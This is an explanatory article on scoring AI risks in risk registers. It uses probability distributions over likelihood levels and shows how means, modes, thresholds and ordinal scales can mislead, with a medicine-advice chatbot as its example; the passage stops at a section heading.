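# Scoring uncertain AI risks with probability distributions instead of single values

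## Background: risk registers, likelihood levels and scores that show uncertainty

A risk register is a table of identified risks, each with a description, a score, an owner and a planned response. Companies and project teams in many industries keep risk registers, and organisations that build or deploy artificial intelligence now do too. The score determines which risks get attention first. It is usually a single number that combines one judgement of how likely the harm is with one of how bad it would be. Semi-quantitative Bayesian scoring replaces the single judgement of likelihood with a set of probabilities, so that readers of the register can see how sure the assessors were.

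Teams fill in the register at the end of risk identification, the stage at which they look for things that could go wrong, along with their causes and consequences. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the team should also record the scope and assumptions of its search, the methods it used and every later change. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, prescribes the same structure for every entry: an element of the system, a way it can fail and the resulting safety or security hazard. The framework also suggests keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, which keeps the list manageable but leaves out failures nobody has yet documented.

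Suppose a company has put a language model online to answer the public's questions about medicines. Nearly all of its answers are sound, but when a user mentions one uncommon combination of drugs, it sometimes recommends a dose that could do serious harm. Testers have seen this a few times, and nobody knows how often real users will trigger it. The register entry would include a description of the failure, its owner (the product manager), the planned response (a filter that sends questions about this combination to a pharmacist), and a score.

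In the European Union such a register has a legal use, since Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a documented risk management system for every high-risk AI system. The Spanish supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), places this duty on the provider that develops the system, not on organisations that only use it. *EU AI Act Technical Documentation (Full Text)* (2026), a compliance manual from Standard Intelligence, which sells software for preparing the documents the Act demands, describes how to maintain the register. An assessor keeps it up to date, and a governance lead convenes a review, commonly every quarter, with an extra one after a serious incident or a marked change in who uses the system. A version-controlled spreadsheet is enough for the register, but each change needs a date, a name and a reason, because a regulator may later want to see how the organisation responded to events.

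### Likelihood times impact

The usual score is a likelihood level multiplied by an impact level. Standard Intelligence defines the five likelihood levels by the kind of evidence that exists for the failure.

| Likelihood level | Evidence for the failure |
|---|---|
| Rare (1) | None in comparable systems; it would take a highly improbable set of conditions |
| Unlikely (2) | Documented cases in comparable systems, under materially different conditions |
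| Possible (3) | Cases under broadly similar conditions, or at low frequency in testing |
| Likely (4) | Cases in testing or early production, or a known characteristic of the model's architecture |
| Almost certain (5) | Repeated cases in operation, which will recur without further mitigation |

The medicine failure occurred at a low rate in testing, which suggests a rating of "possible". An assessor who focuses on the fact that it occurred at all could defend "likely".

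Impact runs from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), and the assessor rates it separately for health and safety, fundamental rights, operations and reputation. Only the highest of the four ratings enters the score, so that a grave harm to health does not disappear in an average with three mild ratings. For the medicine entry the ratings might be 4 for health, 2 for rights, 1 for operations and 3 for reputation. The impact is then 4, and with a likelihood of 3 the score is 12. The full five-by-five matrix looks like this, with scores of 12 and above in bold:

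| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Significant (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | 5 | 10 | **15** | **20** | **25** |
| Likely (4) | 4 | 8 | **12** | **16** | **20** |
| Possible (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | **12** | **15** |
| Unlikely (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rare (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Standard Intelligence gives 12 as the typical treatment threshold. The team must document specific mitigation measures for any risk that scores 12 or more, while the governance lead may accept and sign for a risk that scores lower. The medicine entry only just qualifies for treatment. If the assessor had chosen "unlikely", the score would have been 8 and the company could have left the model as it was. A catastrophic harm that the assessor thinks unlikely also falls below the threshold, with a score of 10.

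Other organisations use other scales. An example in AESIA's guidance uses three levels of probability and five of impact, for a maximum score of 15, and sets the acceptable level at 4 for a system that helps decide who gets promoted. The leak of employees' personal data scores 3 × 4 = 12. Controls on access to the database reduce the score to 4, and the provider may then accept the remaining risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI company that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a number between 1 and 64. A score of 12 is therefore close to the top of AESIA's scale, near the bottom of the company's and in the middle of a third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers of the most capable models also include basic matrices in their published safety frameworks.

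AESIA calls risk assessment a qualitative and subjective exercise, and asks for consistency across cases rather than numerical accuracy. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, treat this reliance on subjective scoring as a weakness of current practice. To address this subjectivity, the Standard Intelligence manual uses written reasons for every score and "calibration workshops", in which assessors independently score five to ten reference scenarios, compare results and agree on common answers. The workshops usefully make assessors more consistent with one another, but they do not check whether events that assessors call likely happen more often than those they call unlikely. Calibration in the forecasting sense, meaning the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, also requires comparing scores with what happens.

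### Labels, scores and measurements

NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes three kinds of risk assessment by what their values mean. A qualitative assessment uses nonnumerical categories or levels, such as calling the medicine risk "moderate" or bigger than some other risk. A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment. For example, two expected poisonings a year is twice as many as one in any context. A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins, scales or representative numbers whose values do not keep their meaning in other contexts. The 12 in the medicine entry is one such number. It ranks above an 8 in the same register, but it does not represent one and a half times as much harm.

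A fully quantitative treatment requires much more. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes it as computing the probability and consequences of each failure scenario, which gives a probability distribution over outcomes. For AI systems, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) split the work into building scenarios, which trace the causal path from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI risk continually, reduces the result to one quantity, the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. For the medicine model, the company would need the number of users who mention the drug combination, the share of those conversations in which the model errs, the share of users who follow the advice, and the injuries that result. It has none of these figures yet. Such figures are usually missing for a new failure, which is why a method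 that uses levels is appealing.

A semi-quantitative method remains semi-quantitative when it spreads probability over the levels. The probabilities are ordinary probabilities, but the levels are still ordered labels, so the step from "rare" to "unlikely" need not be the same size as the step from "likely" to "almost certain".

### Chance, ignorance and degrees of belief

Part of the uncertainty about the medicine entry is chance. Even if the company knew that exactly one conversation in 100,000 sets off the failure, it could not predict when the next failure would happen. The rest comes from not knowing the true rate, which might be one in 10,000 or one in ten million. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Further testing can reduce it, but not the chance variation.

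CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates ignorance with a die whose faces are only partly known. Two of the six faces cannot be stars, so the probability of rolling a star is at most 4 in 6. The exact probability depends on the faces that nobody has identified. Rolling the die repeatedly would not make the next roll less random, but inspecting it would show what is on the faces.

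The New Zealand government warns in *Assess the likelihood of risks happening* (Digital.govt.nz) that a lack of figures on how often a risk has occurred does not mean its likelihood is low. Assessors who lack data may still be tempted to score low, and because they must enter a single level, they cannot record that they do not know.

The probabilities in a distributional score can be read as degrees of belief. On this reading, an assessor who puts 40% on "possible" believes it is the right level about as strongly as she would expect to draw a red ball from an urn that holds 40 red balls and 60 white ones. She is not reporting that this level turned out to be right in 40 of 100 similar cases. She gives each of the five levels such a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Because the score expresses belief, two competent assessors with different experience may give different distributions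 without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

Beliefs of this kind should change when evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule states by how much. The probability held before the evidence is the prior, the one held afterwards is the posterior, and the rule is

posterior = prior × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (overall probability of the evidence).

Say that the company has installed its filter, and an engineer thinks it as likely as not that the failure is still there. Her prior is 50%. She runs a test that exposes the failure four times out of five when it is present and never raises a false alarm, and the test finds nothing. If the failure remains, a clean result had a 20% chance; if the filter has cured it, a clean result was certain. The overall probability of a clean result is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so her posterior for a remaining failure is 0.5 × 0.2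 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. The test has moved her a long way without making her certain. (Statisticians call the first term in brackets the "likelihood", which has nothing to do with the likelihood levels of a register.)

### The procedure in the Standard Intelligence manual

Standard Intelligence offers semi-quantitative Bayesian scoring for risks where a team cannot confidently tell the likelihood levels apart. Each assessor distributes probability over the five levels. The manual's example is 10% rare, 30% unlikely, 40% possible, 15% likely and 5% almost certain. The team then aggregates the assessors' distributions and reports an expected value and a "confidence interval" alongside the risk. The manual's reason is that two risks can have the same expected value while the assessors know far more about one than the other, and a point estimate does not show this difference.

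The expected value is the average of the level numbers, each weighted by its probability. For the example distribution, it is 0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.75, a little under "possible". MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* applies the same calculation to experts' distributions over five levels of severity.

The manual does not fix the share of probability that the interval should hold, and it has no rule for choosing between possible ranges. In the example, the levels from "rare" to "likely" hold 95% of the probability and those from "unlikely" to "almost certain" hold 90%, so either range could pass for a 90% interval. The manual also uses the term "confidence interval" loosely. Strictly, a confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, and here there are no samples. The correct term for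 a range that holds a stated share of somebody's belief is "credible interval".

The team must also choose how to aggregate the distributions, because the manual calls for documenting the method but doesn't specify one. It is also unclear whether the team should multiply impact by the expected value instead of the single level. The choice matters for the medicine entry, where the expected value gives 2.75 × 4 = 11, just under the treatment threshold, while the most probable level gives 3 × 4 = 12.

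Standard Intelligence recommends the procedure for a system's ten highest risks, and for any risk on which assessors differ by more than one point on the standard scale, as when one says "unlikely" and another "likely". In another version of the text, Standard Intelligence omits the top-ten rule and says the extra effort is justified for high-stakes risks, where a wrong point estimate would have serious consequences. Most governance software cannot record distributions, so the team may have to write its own script or web form. Standard Intelligence's long worked example follows a recruitment screening system whose assessors arrive at ten consolidated risks. The top-ten rule would cover all of them, but the example includes only ordinary scoring on the five-by-five matrix.

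All this comes from a compliance manual meant to help companies produce documents that will stand up to inspection. The manual calls the procedure more defensible than a forced point estimate but reports no test of it. It doesn't compare registers scored both ways or show how well assessors' probabilities matched later events.

The procedure is also only partly Bayesian. It treats probabilities as degrees of belief, but it has no step for updating them on evidence. Elsewhere in the manual, Standard Intelligence does require the team to revise the register when monitoring of the deployed system changes the assessment of a risk, and to record which finding prompted the revision. It does not specify how far the probabilities should move. If the medicine model gave no harmful answers in three months of use, the assessors would know that they had to review the entry, but not how much of the 40%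 on "possible" to move to "unlikely".

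## What a single score leaves out, and when that matters

Suppose an assessor's view of how likely the medicine failure is, whose impact is 4, matches the example distribution in the Standard Intelligence manual. Multiplying each likelihood level by 4 gives a distribution over scores: 10% on 4, 30% on 8, 40% on 12, 15% on 16 and 5% on 20. The register takes only one score, so she must reduce the five possibilities to a single number, and she can defend several ways of doing it.

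| Summary of the distribution | Likelihood | Score | Reaches the threshold of 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean level | 2.75 | 11 | No |
| Most probable level (the mode) | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Middle level (the median) | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Lowest level with at least a 90% chance that the truth is no higher | 4 | 16 | Yes |

The company may leave the model as it was if she enters the mean, but it has to install a filter if she enters the most probable level. Her beliefs about the failure are the same either way, and a reader who sees only "11" or "12" cannot tell that she chose between two ways of summarizing them.

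She could instead report the exceedance probability, which is the probability that the score is at or above the threshold. Here it is 40% + 15% + 5% = 60%. She therefore thinks the risk more likely than not meets the threshold, even though its mean score is below it. The low scores lower the mean by 2 points from 12, and the high scores raise it by only 1.

Whether 60% is enough to justify treatment depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. If M is the harm from leaving a dangerous flaw untreated and U is the harm from an unnecessary filter, treatment has the lower expected harm when 0.6 × M is greater than 0.4 × U. The company should therefore install the filter unless an unnecessary one would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a missed flaw. Neither 11 nor 12 contains the information needed for this comparison.

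Forecasters face the same problem when a client wants one number. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that a forecaster should report the mean of her distribution to minimize expected squared error, and the median to minimize expected absolute error. Without instructions, some people report means, others medians or modes, and others a deliberately high or low value.

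Gneiting shows the consequences with a simulation of a volatile daily asset price. A "statistician" who knows how the simulation generates prices forecasts the true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician wins easily on squared error. But the pessimist narrowly beats her on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist beats her on error relative to the forecast. To avoid this problem, forecasters need to be told in advance which feature of their distribution to report. A risk team could do this by writing "enter the most probable level" at the top of the column.

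A person's single figure may not match their own distribution. When the two differ in surveys of US economic forecasters, the single figure tends to be more optimistic. *Probability distributions or point predictions?* (2014), which examines such surveys, still finds a role for asking for the single figure directly. Recording both would let a risk team see where they conflict.

### Two risks with the same mean

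Two other entries each have an impact of 4. One is a well-studied failure, and years of logs make the assessor confident that its likelihood is "possible". The other is a new failure that nobody has investigated, and the assessor puts 20% on each of the five likelihood levels. Both have a mean likelihood level of 3 and a mean score of 12.

The well-studied failure has no chance of scoring 16 or more, while the new one has a 40% chance, including a 20% chance of scoring 20. The new failure also has a 40% chance of scoring 8 or less, in which case treating it would waste money. Two AI risks with equal mean severity may likewise differ greatly in the probability of catastrophe.

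A mean of 3 can also come from disagreement. If half the team is sure a failure is "unlikely" and the other half is sure it is "likely", the average is "possible", a level nobody on the team chose. The disagreement might be the most useful thing in the entry, because it could mean that one group has seen test results the other has not. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that work on catastrophic AI risks, where experts dispute both the scenarios and the numbers, seldom gives explicit probabilities and usually conveys uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios, which a score on its own leaves out.

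The spread also determines how far an assessor should revise her estimate when new evidence arrives. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015), a study of how the US drug regulator handles uncertainty, compares two treatments that each have an estimated 50% chance of success. The first estimate is as firm as if doctors had seen 100 successes in 200 cases. For the second treatment, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable. After one more success, the first estimate rises to 50.2% (101/201) and the second to 67%. Similarly, a quarter without incidents should barely affect the score of the well-studied failure but could change the new one's a lot, and the two scores of 12 don't show this difference.

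The reader also can't tell whether a later change in the score reflects a real development or just noise. Suppose an assessor puts 38% on "possible" and 36% on "likely", and enters "possible". Three months later, her estimate has shifted by two percentage points from "possible" to "likely", so she enters "likely". Her mean level has risen by only 0.02, but the score has jumped from 12 to 16. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes such jumps at the borders between categories, and notes that people answer the same question differently depending on the day and what they have just been doing. If the score for the well-studied failure had gone from 12 to 16, the change would probably have reflected something that happened.

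Krisper also observes that every judgement placed in a category takes on that category's range, which hides both unusual precision and ignorance. People who have to act on the register must then guess how solid the evidence is, and if they guess wrong, they act with too much or too little confidence. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats this danger as a failure by the experts.

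### When likelihood and impact depend on each other

So far the impact has been fixed at 4. If it is uncertain too, the team might calculate the mean likelihood and the mean impact separately and multiply them. This gives the mean score only if the two are uncorrelated. In general,

mean of (likelihood × impact) = mean likelihood × mean impact + covariance.

The covariance of likelihood and impact is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when high likelihood tends to go with high impact, and negative when high likelihood tends to go with low impact.

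Suppose the company does not know whether the medicine model errs on one combination of drugs or on a whole class of them, some more dangerous, and thinks the two equally probable. If the flaw is narrow, the likelihood is 2 and the impact 3, for a score of 6. If it is wide, the likelihood is 4 and the impact 5, for a score of 20. The mean likelihood is 3 and the mean impact is 4, which multiply to 12, but the mean score is (6 + 20) ÷ 2 = 13. Now suppose instead that the model makes either frequent errors of moderate impact (4 × 3 = 12) or infrequent catastrophic ones (2 × 5 = 10), again with equal probability. The separate means are still 3 and 4, but the mean score is 11. Multiplying the means gives 12 in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

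The gap can be larger for measured quantities. If a failure is equally likely to have a 1 in 100 chance of injuring 100 people or a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one, the expected number of injuries is about 0.5. Multiplying the mean chance by the mean number of people gives about 0.25, half the correct figure.

The Standard Intelligence procedure cannot capture this effect, because assessors spread their probability over likelihood alone. To capture it, they would have to assign probabilities to pairs of levels, such as "likely and catastrophic". Risk scoring in other fields has the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that some simpler models of cybersecurity risk treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, criticise a formula that sets priorities for defence against terrorism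 by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. They argue that the correlations it omits can reverse its rankings.

Single scores also leave out correlations between entries. Many teams work down a list of scores until the budget runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, points out that this may not select the set of actions that reduces risk most when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, two filters at the top of the list might rely on the same classifier and fail together. Adding a distribution to each entry does not solve this, because separate distributions don't show how the entries depend on each other.

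### The argument that the mean is enough

Decision analysts have a serious objection to recording all this uncertainty. Suppose that a patient will take a drug once and must decide now, with no opportunity to learn more. In an example from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the probability of a side effect might be 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%, and the regulator considers these values to have probabilities of 5%, 5%, 17.8% and 72.2%. The overall probability of the side effect is

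0.05 × 10% + 0.05 × 5% + 0.178 × 1% + 0.722 × 0.1% = 1.0002%.

If a drug's risk of causing a side effect is uncertain, with a mean of 1%, a patient who takes it has a 1% chance of suffering the side effect. He has no reason to prefer another drug whose risk is known to be exactly 1%, because the mean already accounts for the spread of possible risks.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, treats a person's uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive number", which she would adopt as the probability if she knew it. Without further information, consistency requires her to use the mean of her distribution for this number, not the median, as the probability of a single occurrence and as the basis for any decision. In *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) draw the practical conclusion that quantifying uncertainty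 about probabilities, as official guidance urges analysts to do, has no value for a final decision that has to rest on what people know today.

Acting on the high end of the range can mean choosing the greater overall risk. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) illustrates this with a choice between two chemicals. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. Many people would choose A to be safe, but the overall risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. Risk aversion does not justify choosing A, because both chemicals have the same two possible outcomes for a person, getting cancer or not getting it.

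High estimates can also put risks in the wrong order. If A is actually twice as dangerous as B, but analysts overstate A by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 10, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. Small margins of caution also multiply, so doubling each of five factors in a product makes the result 32 times too large. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, from the National Academies Press, argues that mean-value estimates would minimise the social cost of errors, though it acknowledges that the costs of large errors vary. Not everyone accepts this criticism of caution. Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, warns US regulators against hastily lowering their estimates and wants to keep the virtues of both good science and prudence.

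The objection is sound, but it concerns the mean probability of harm, and a register gives a mean level. Nichols and Zeckhauser expect the mean to be generally higher than the most likely estimate. In their example, a risk that is 90% likely to be 1 in 100,000 and 10% likely to be 1 in 10,000 has a mean of about 2 in 100,000. In the medicine entry, the mean level was below the most probable one because the level numbers rise in equal steps, while the probabilities behind them may not. If, for illustration, "rare" means 1 in 100,000 and each level is ten times as probable as the one before, up to 1 in 10 for "almost certain", the example distribution has a mean probability of about 7 in 1,000. This is seven times the value for "possible" and not far below the value for "likely", which is 1 in 100. The 5% on "almost certain" accounts for nearly three quarters of this mean.

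On the same assumption, the new failure with 20% on every level has a mean probability of about 22 in 1,000, against 1 in 1,000 for the well-studied one. The two have the same score, but by the decision analysts' criterion, the mean, the new failure is about 22 times as probable. Someone who accepts the argument for the mean should therefore reject both 11 and 12 as summaries of the medicine entry. She also needs the distribution to calculate the right mean, which is why Nichols and Zeckhauser ask scientists to report how likely each estimate is to be correct before policy makers use the average.

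### Conditions under which the mean is not enough

The argument assumes that a decision maker weighs the expected harm against the cost of preventing it. But a register with a fixed threshold of 12 triggers risk treatment when a score rises from 11 to 12 and not when it rises from 4 to 11. Viscusi and Zeckhauser show how separate cutoffs for safety and benefit can rule out worthwhile medical treatments. Zeckhauser's wife had a bone marrow transplant that carried a 4% risk of death, and her doctors guessed that it improved her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. A fixed limit of 3% on treatment deaths would have excluded it. A firm believer in expected values would abolish such limits, but as long as an organisation keeps them, its managers have a reason to ask how much probability lies on each side. Krisper prefers a limit that is itself a set of probabilities, such as how large a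 loss the organisation would tolerate with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, and managers can't check a mean against such a limit.

Repeated exposure also matters because every user of the medicine service talks to the same model, so a flaw that exists for one exists for all. A flaw known to cause failure in 1% of relevant conversations has the same expected failure rate as a suspected flaw that has a 90% chance of not existing and a 10% chance of causing failure in 10% of them. Over many conversations, though, the suspected flaw would cause either no failures or about ten times as many as the known one.

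| | Known flaw | Suspected flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure in one conversation | 1% | 1% |
| Expected failures in 100 conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one failure in 100 | 63% | 10% |
| Probability of five or more failures in 100 | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| Probability that the next conversation fails, after a first failure | 1% | 10% |

The two flaws are equivalent for a single conversation, as the argument for the mean requires, but very different for a hundred. Howard proves that the probability of a given number of failures in *n* trials depends on the first *n* moments of the distribution, which are the averages of the failure probability and its powers up to the *n*th. The mean is only the first of these. He also calculates that, in a group of nuclear power plants with a low probability of failure, one failure can significantly raise the probability that another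 plant will fail.

A company that minds every failure equally should be indifferent between the two flaws, even over many conversations, because the expected number of failures is the same. The difference between the flaws affects its choice when losses are irreversible or grow out of proportion to the number of failures. If a single death would close the company for good, the suspected flaw is preferable because it will probably never cause one. If the company could survive isolated failures but not a cluster, the known flaw is preferable. A rule that simply penalizes wide distributions would get the first case wrong, because the more uncertain flaw is the better choice there.

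Nichols and Zeckhauser consider a version of this objection for society as a whole. If a million people were exposed to one of their two chemicals, A would cause about 100 cancers a year, while B would have a 5% chance of causing 1,000 and would otherwise cause none. (The article mistakenly gives a tenth of these numbers, but this does not affect the comparison.) Some people hold that the loss from a disaster grows with the square of the number of deaths. If each cancer counts as a death, A's expected loss on this view is 100², or 10,000, and B's is 5% of 1,000², or 50,000, so B becomes the worse choice. Nichols and Zeckhauser are extremely sceptical of this view, and add that even if it were right, it would not justify inflating the estimates of risk. That is correct, but a decision maker who holds the view needs the probabilities of 0 and 1,000 cancers to apply it, not just the mean of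 50.

The last assumption is that nobody can learn anything before the decision is final. Viscusi and Zeckhauser drop this assumption in an example with two periods of treatment. One treatment is known to work half the time, and the other has a completely unknown success rate with a mean of 50%. A patient who uses the known treatment twice can expect one healthy period. If he starts with the unknown treatment and switches only if it fails, he can expect about 1.085 healthy periods. The gain comes entirely from the uncertainty, and it disappears if he cannot switch. Similarly, a company that can withdraw a model has more reason to try an uncertain one than a company that cannot, provided the failures it would learn from are reversible.

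A company can also learn by testing the model before release, but the test matters for the decision only if a result could change it. Decision analysts study this under the name "value of information". *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) gives the example of a choice among three sites, where one factor may strongly affect the probability without changing which site is best, while another affects it less but is more likely to change the choice. Further analysis should go to the second factor. In the register, an entry with an impact of 2 can never score more than 10, so the spread of its likelihood doesn't affect whether it needs treatment. For the medicine entry, which has an impact of 4, a test that separates "unlikely" from "possible" could settle whether the company has to install the filter, but one that separates "likely" from "almost certain"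 could not, because both levels are above the threshold.

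## Defining the event and the scale before anyone scores

Assessors must agree on what "unlikely" and "possible" describe before a test can show which word fits the medicine failure. The register entry names a failure but does not yet define an event that either happens or doesn't.

Suppose two assessors have read the same test reports and agree on every fact in them. Without a filter, the model recommends the dangerous dose in one of every 1,000 conversations about the combination. The company expects 2,000 such conversations a year. The filter would stop 95% of the dangerous answers, and one in ten users who receive such an answer would come to harm. The assessors also agree, for illustration, that the five likelihood levels stand for probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%. They could still defend any level except "likely":

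| Event the assessor has in mind | Probability | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous answer in one conversation, no filter | 0.1% | Rare |
| At least one dangerous answer in a month, no filter | 15% | Possible |
| At least one dangerous answer in a year, no filter | 86% | Almost certain |
| At least one dangerous answer in a year, with the filter | 9.5% | Possible |
| At least one user harmed in a year, with the filter | 1% | Unlikely |

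If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in a year without the filter is 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%. With an impact of 4, the score could be anything from 4 to 20. One assessor might enter "rare" because she is thinking of a single conversation, while a colleague enters "almost certain" because he is thinking of a year. They can agree about the model and still give these answers. More testing would not resolve the difference, and the average of their answers would describe neither event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives misunderstood definitions as one cause of artificial disagreement.

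### What the definition has to include

Likelihood and impact must refer to the same outcome. The rating of 4 for health describes an injured user, so the likelihood should be the likelihood of injury. If an assessor instead enters the likelihood of a dangerous answer, the injury looks about ten times as probable as she believes it is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which borrows methods from nuclear and aerospace safety, avoids this by having assessors estimate the probability of one specified level of harm.

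They also require assessors to record the system's name and version, whether it is a fine-tuned or compressed copy of another model, and whether the assessment covers a single build, a family of versions or future releases as well. If the company's supplier updates the model behind the medicine service, the failure rate could change suddenly, and the old score would describe a model the service no longer uses.

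Exposure is the number of occasions on which the failure could happen. If the service were used ten times as often, the yearly probability of a dangerous answer with the filter in place would rise from 9.5% to 63%, even though the model had not changed. The likelihood levels in the Standard Intelligence manual leave exposure out, so a known characteristic of the model's architecture counts as "likely" even if only two users a year could trigger it.

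The time horizon has a similar effect. A constant probability of 10% a year amounts to 41% over five years. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to estimate the probability over a stated period, such as one year or five, but the note to their table of likelihood levels defines the odds per attempt. The table's examples also mix units, with a hand of poker counted per deal and a lightning strike per year. The scoring instructions in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) are more precise, since judges rate how plausible it is that one specific harm occurs in the United States in 2029.

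Finally, the team has to state which safeguards it assumes. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 24 risks under two scenarios. With no AI-specific mitigations beyond existing practice, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years, and with pragmatic mitigations only five stayed above 10%. A risk register can record both scores, and the difference between them is the assessors' estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

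For the medicine entry, a usable definition might be "In the twelve months after release of version 2.1, with the pharmacist filter running and about 2,000 conversations on this drug combination, at least one user is injured by following the model's advice on dose." The wording is clumsy, but two people who use it will be scoring the same event.

### Why levels cannot simply be averaged

The levels need definitions as well. Krisper uses a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, which sorts scales by the arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale, such as the finishing order of a race, gives only the order of the items. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, has equal steps, so differences and averages make sense. A ratio scale, such as weight or probability, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Likelihood levels are ordinal,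 so the mean level of 2.75 in the earlier example depends on an unstated assumption that the levels are equally spaced.

The way the levels are numbered can decide which risk ranks higher. Suppose an assessor puts 100% on "possible" for a data leak, and 60% on "unlikely" and 40% on "likely" for a mistranslated warning label. With levels numbered 1 to 5, the leak has a mean of 3 and the mistranslation 2.8. With 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, one of the other numberings Krisper lists, the leak has a mean of 4 and the mistranslation 4.4, so the ranking reverses. Summaries that use only the order of the levels do not have this problem. Under either numbering, the median is "possible" for the leak and "unlikely" for the mistranslation, and the probability of "likely" or above is 0 for the leak and 40% for the mistranslation.

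Multiplying levels needs even more justification than averaging them, because it treats the levels as a ratio scale. A guest post published by Wolters Kluwer describes this mistake in safety guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, where the numbers imply that one cell of the matrix is twice as risky as another.

The mistake matters most when each level represents a multiple of the one below it. Suppose each likelihood level is ten times as probable as the one below, and each impact level ten times as harmful. Expected harm is then proportional to 10^(likelihood + impact), so the team should add the levels. A "possible" failure of significant impact (3 + 4) and an "unlikely" catastrophe (2 + 5) both total 7 and have the same expected harm. Multiplying the levels gives 12 and 10, so only the "possible" failure reaches the treatment threshold. According to Krisper, the automotive safety standard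 ISO 26262 adds ranks from three roughly logarithmic scales.

### Pinning the levels to probabilities

A team can justify an average by attaching a probability to each level and averaging the probabilities instead of the level numbers. With the five illustrative values, now read as probabilities per year, the example distribution from the Standard Intelligence manual gives:

| Level | Probability per year | Assessor's weight | Contribution to the mean |
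|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Unlikely | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Possible | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Likely | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Almost certain | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **16.3%** |

The top two levels hold only a fifth of the assessor's belief, but they supply about three quarters of the mean.

A team that averages the levels before converting them to a probability gets a much lower answer. Level 2.75 is three quarters of the way from "unlikely" (1%) to "possible" (10%). On a logarithmic scale, which suits a tenfold step, that is 10^(−1.25), or about 5.6%. This is roughly a third of the mean probability and falls below "possible", whereas the mean falls above it. The results differ because averaging level numbers treats a move from "possible" to "likely" as cancelling a move from "possible" to "unlikely", although the first adds 40 percentage points of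 probability and the second removes nine.

The result still depends on the values chosen for the levels, especially the high ones. Lowering "rare" from 0.1% to 0.01% barely changes the mean, but lowering "likely" from 50% to 30% reduces it to 13.3%. On the tenfold scale in the previous section, where "almost certain" meant 1 in 10, the same spread had a mean of 0.7%. Someone who sees "40% possible" in a register therefore needs the assessors' scale to turn it into a probability. Impact ratings also depend on how the levels are defined, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to their severity definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

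Assessors will usually think of a level as a range. Suppose "rare" means anything below 0.3%, "unlikely" 0.3% to 3%, "possible" 3% to 30%, "likely" 30% to 70%, and "almost certain" anything above 70%. The mean would be about 9% if the true probability were at the bottom of its range, and about 28% if it were at the top. So the 16.3% mean is itself uncertain, and the assessor's percentages do not show this. Wisakanto and colleagues use tenfold bands and argue that broad bands suit unprecedented events better than exact figures, which would seem falsely precise.

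A yearly probability is also uninformative for frequent failures. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, a 90% chance of at least one a year corresponds to about 2.3 expected failures a year. A failure expected three times a year and one expected 3,000 times a year both belong at the top of the scale. For such frequent failures, the team should record the expected number per year.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

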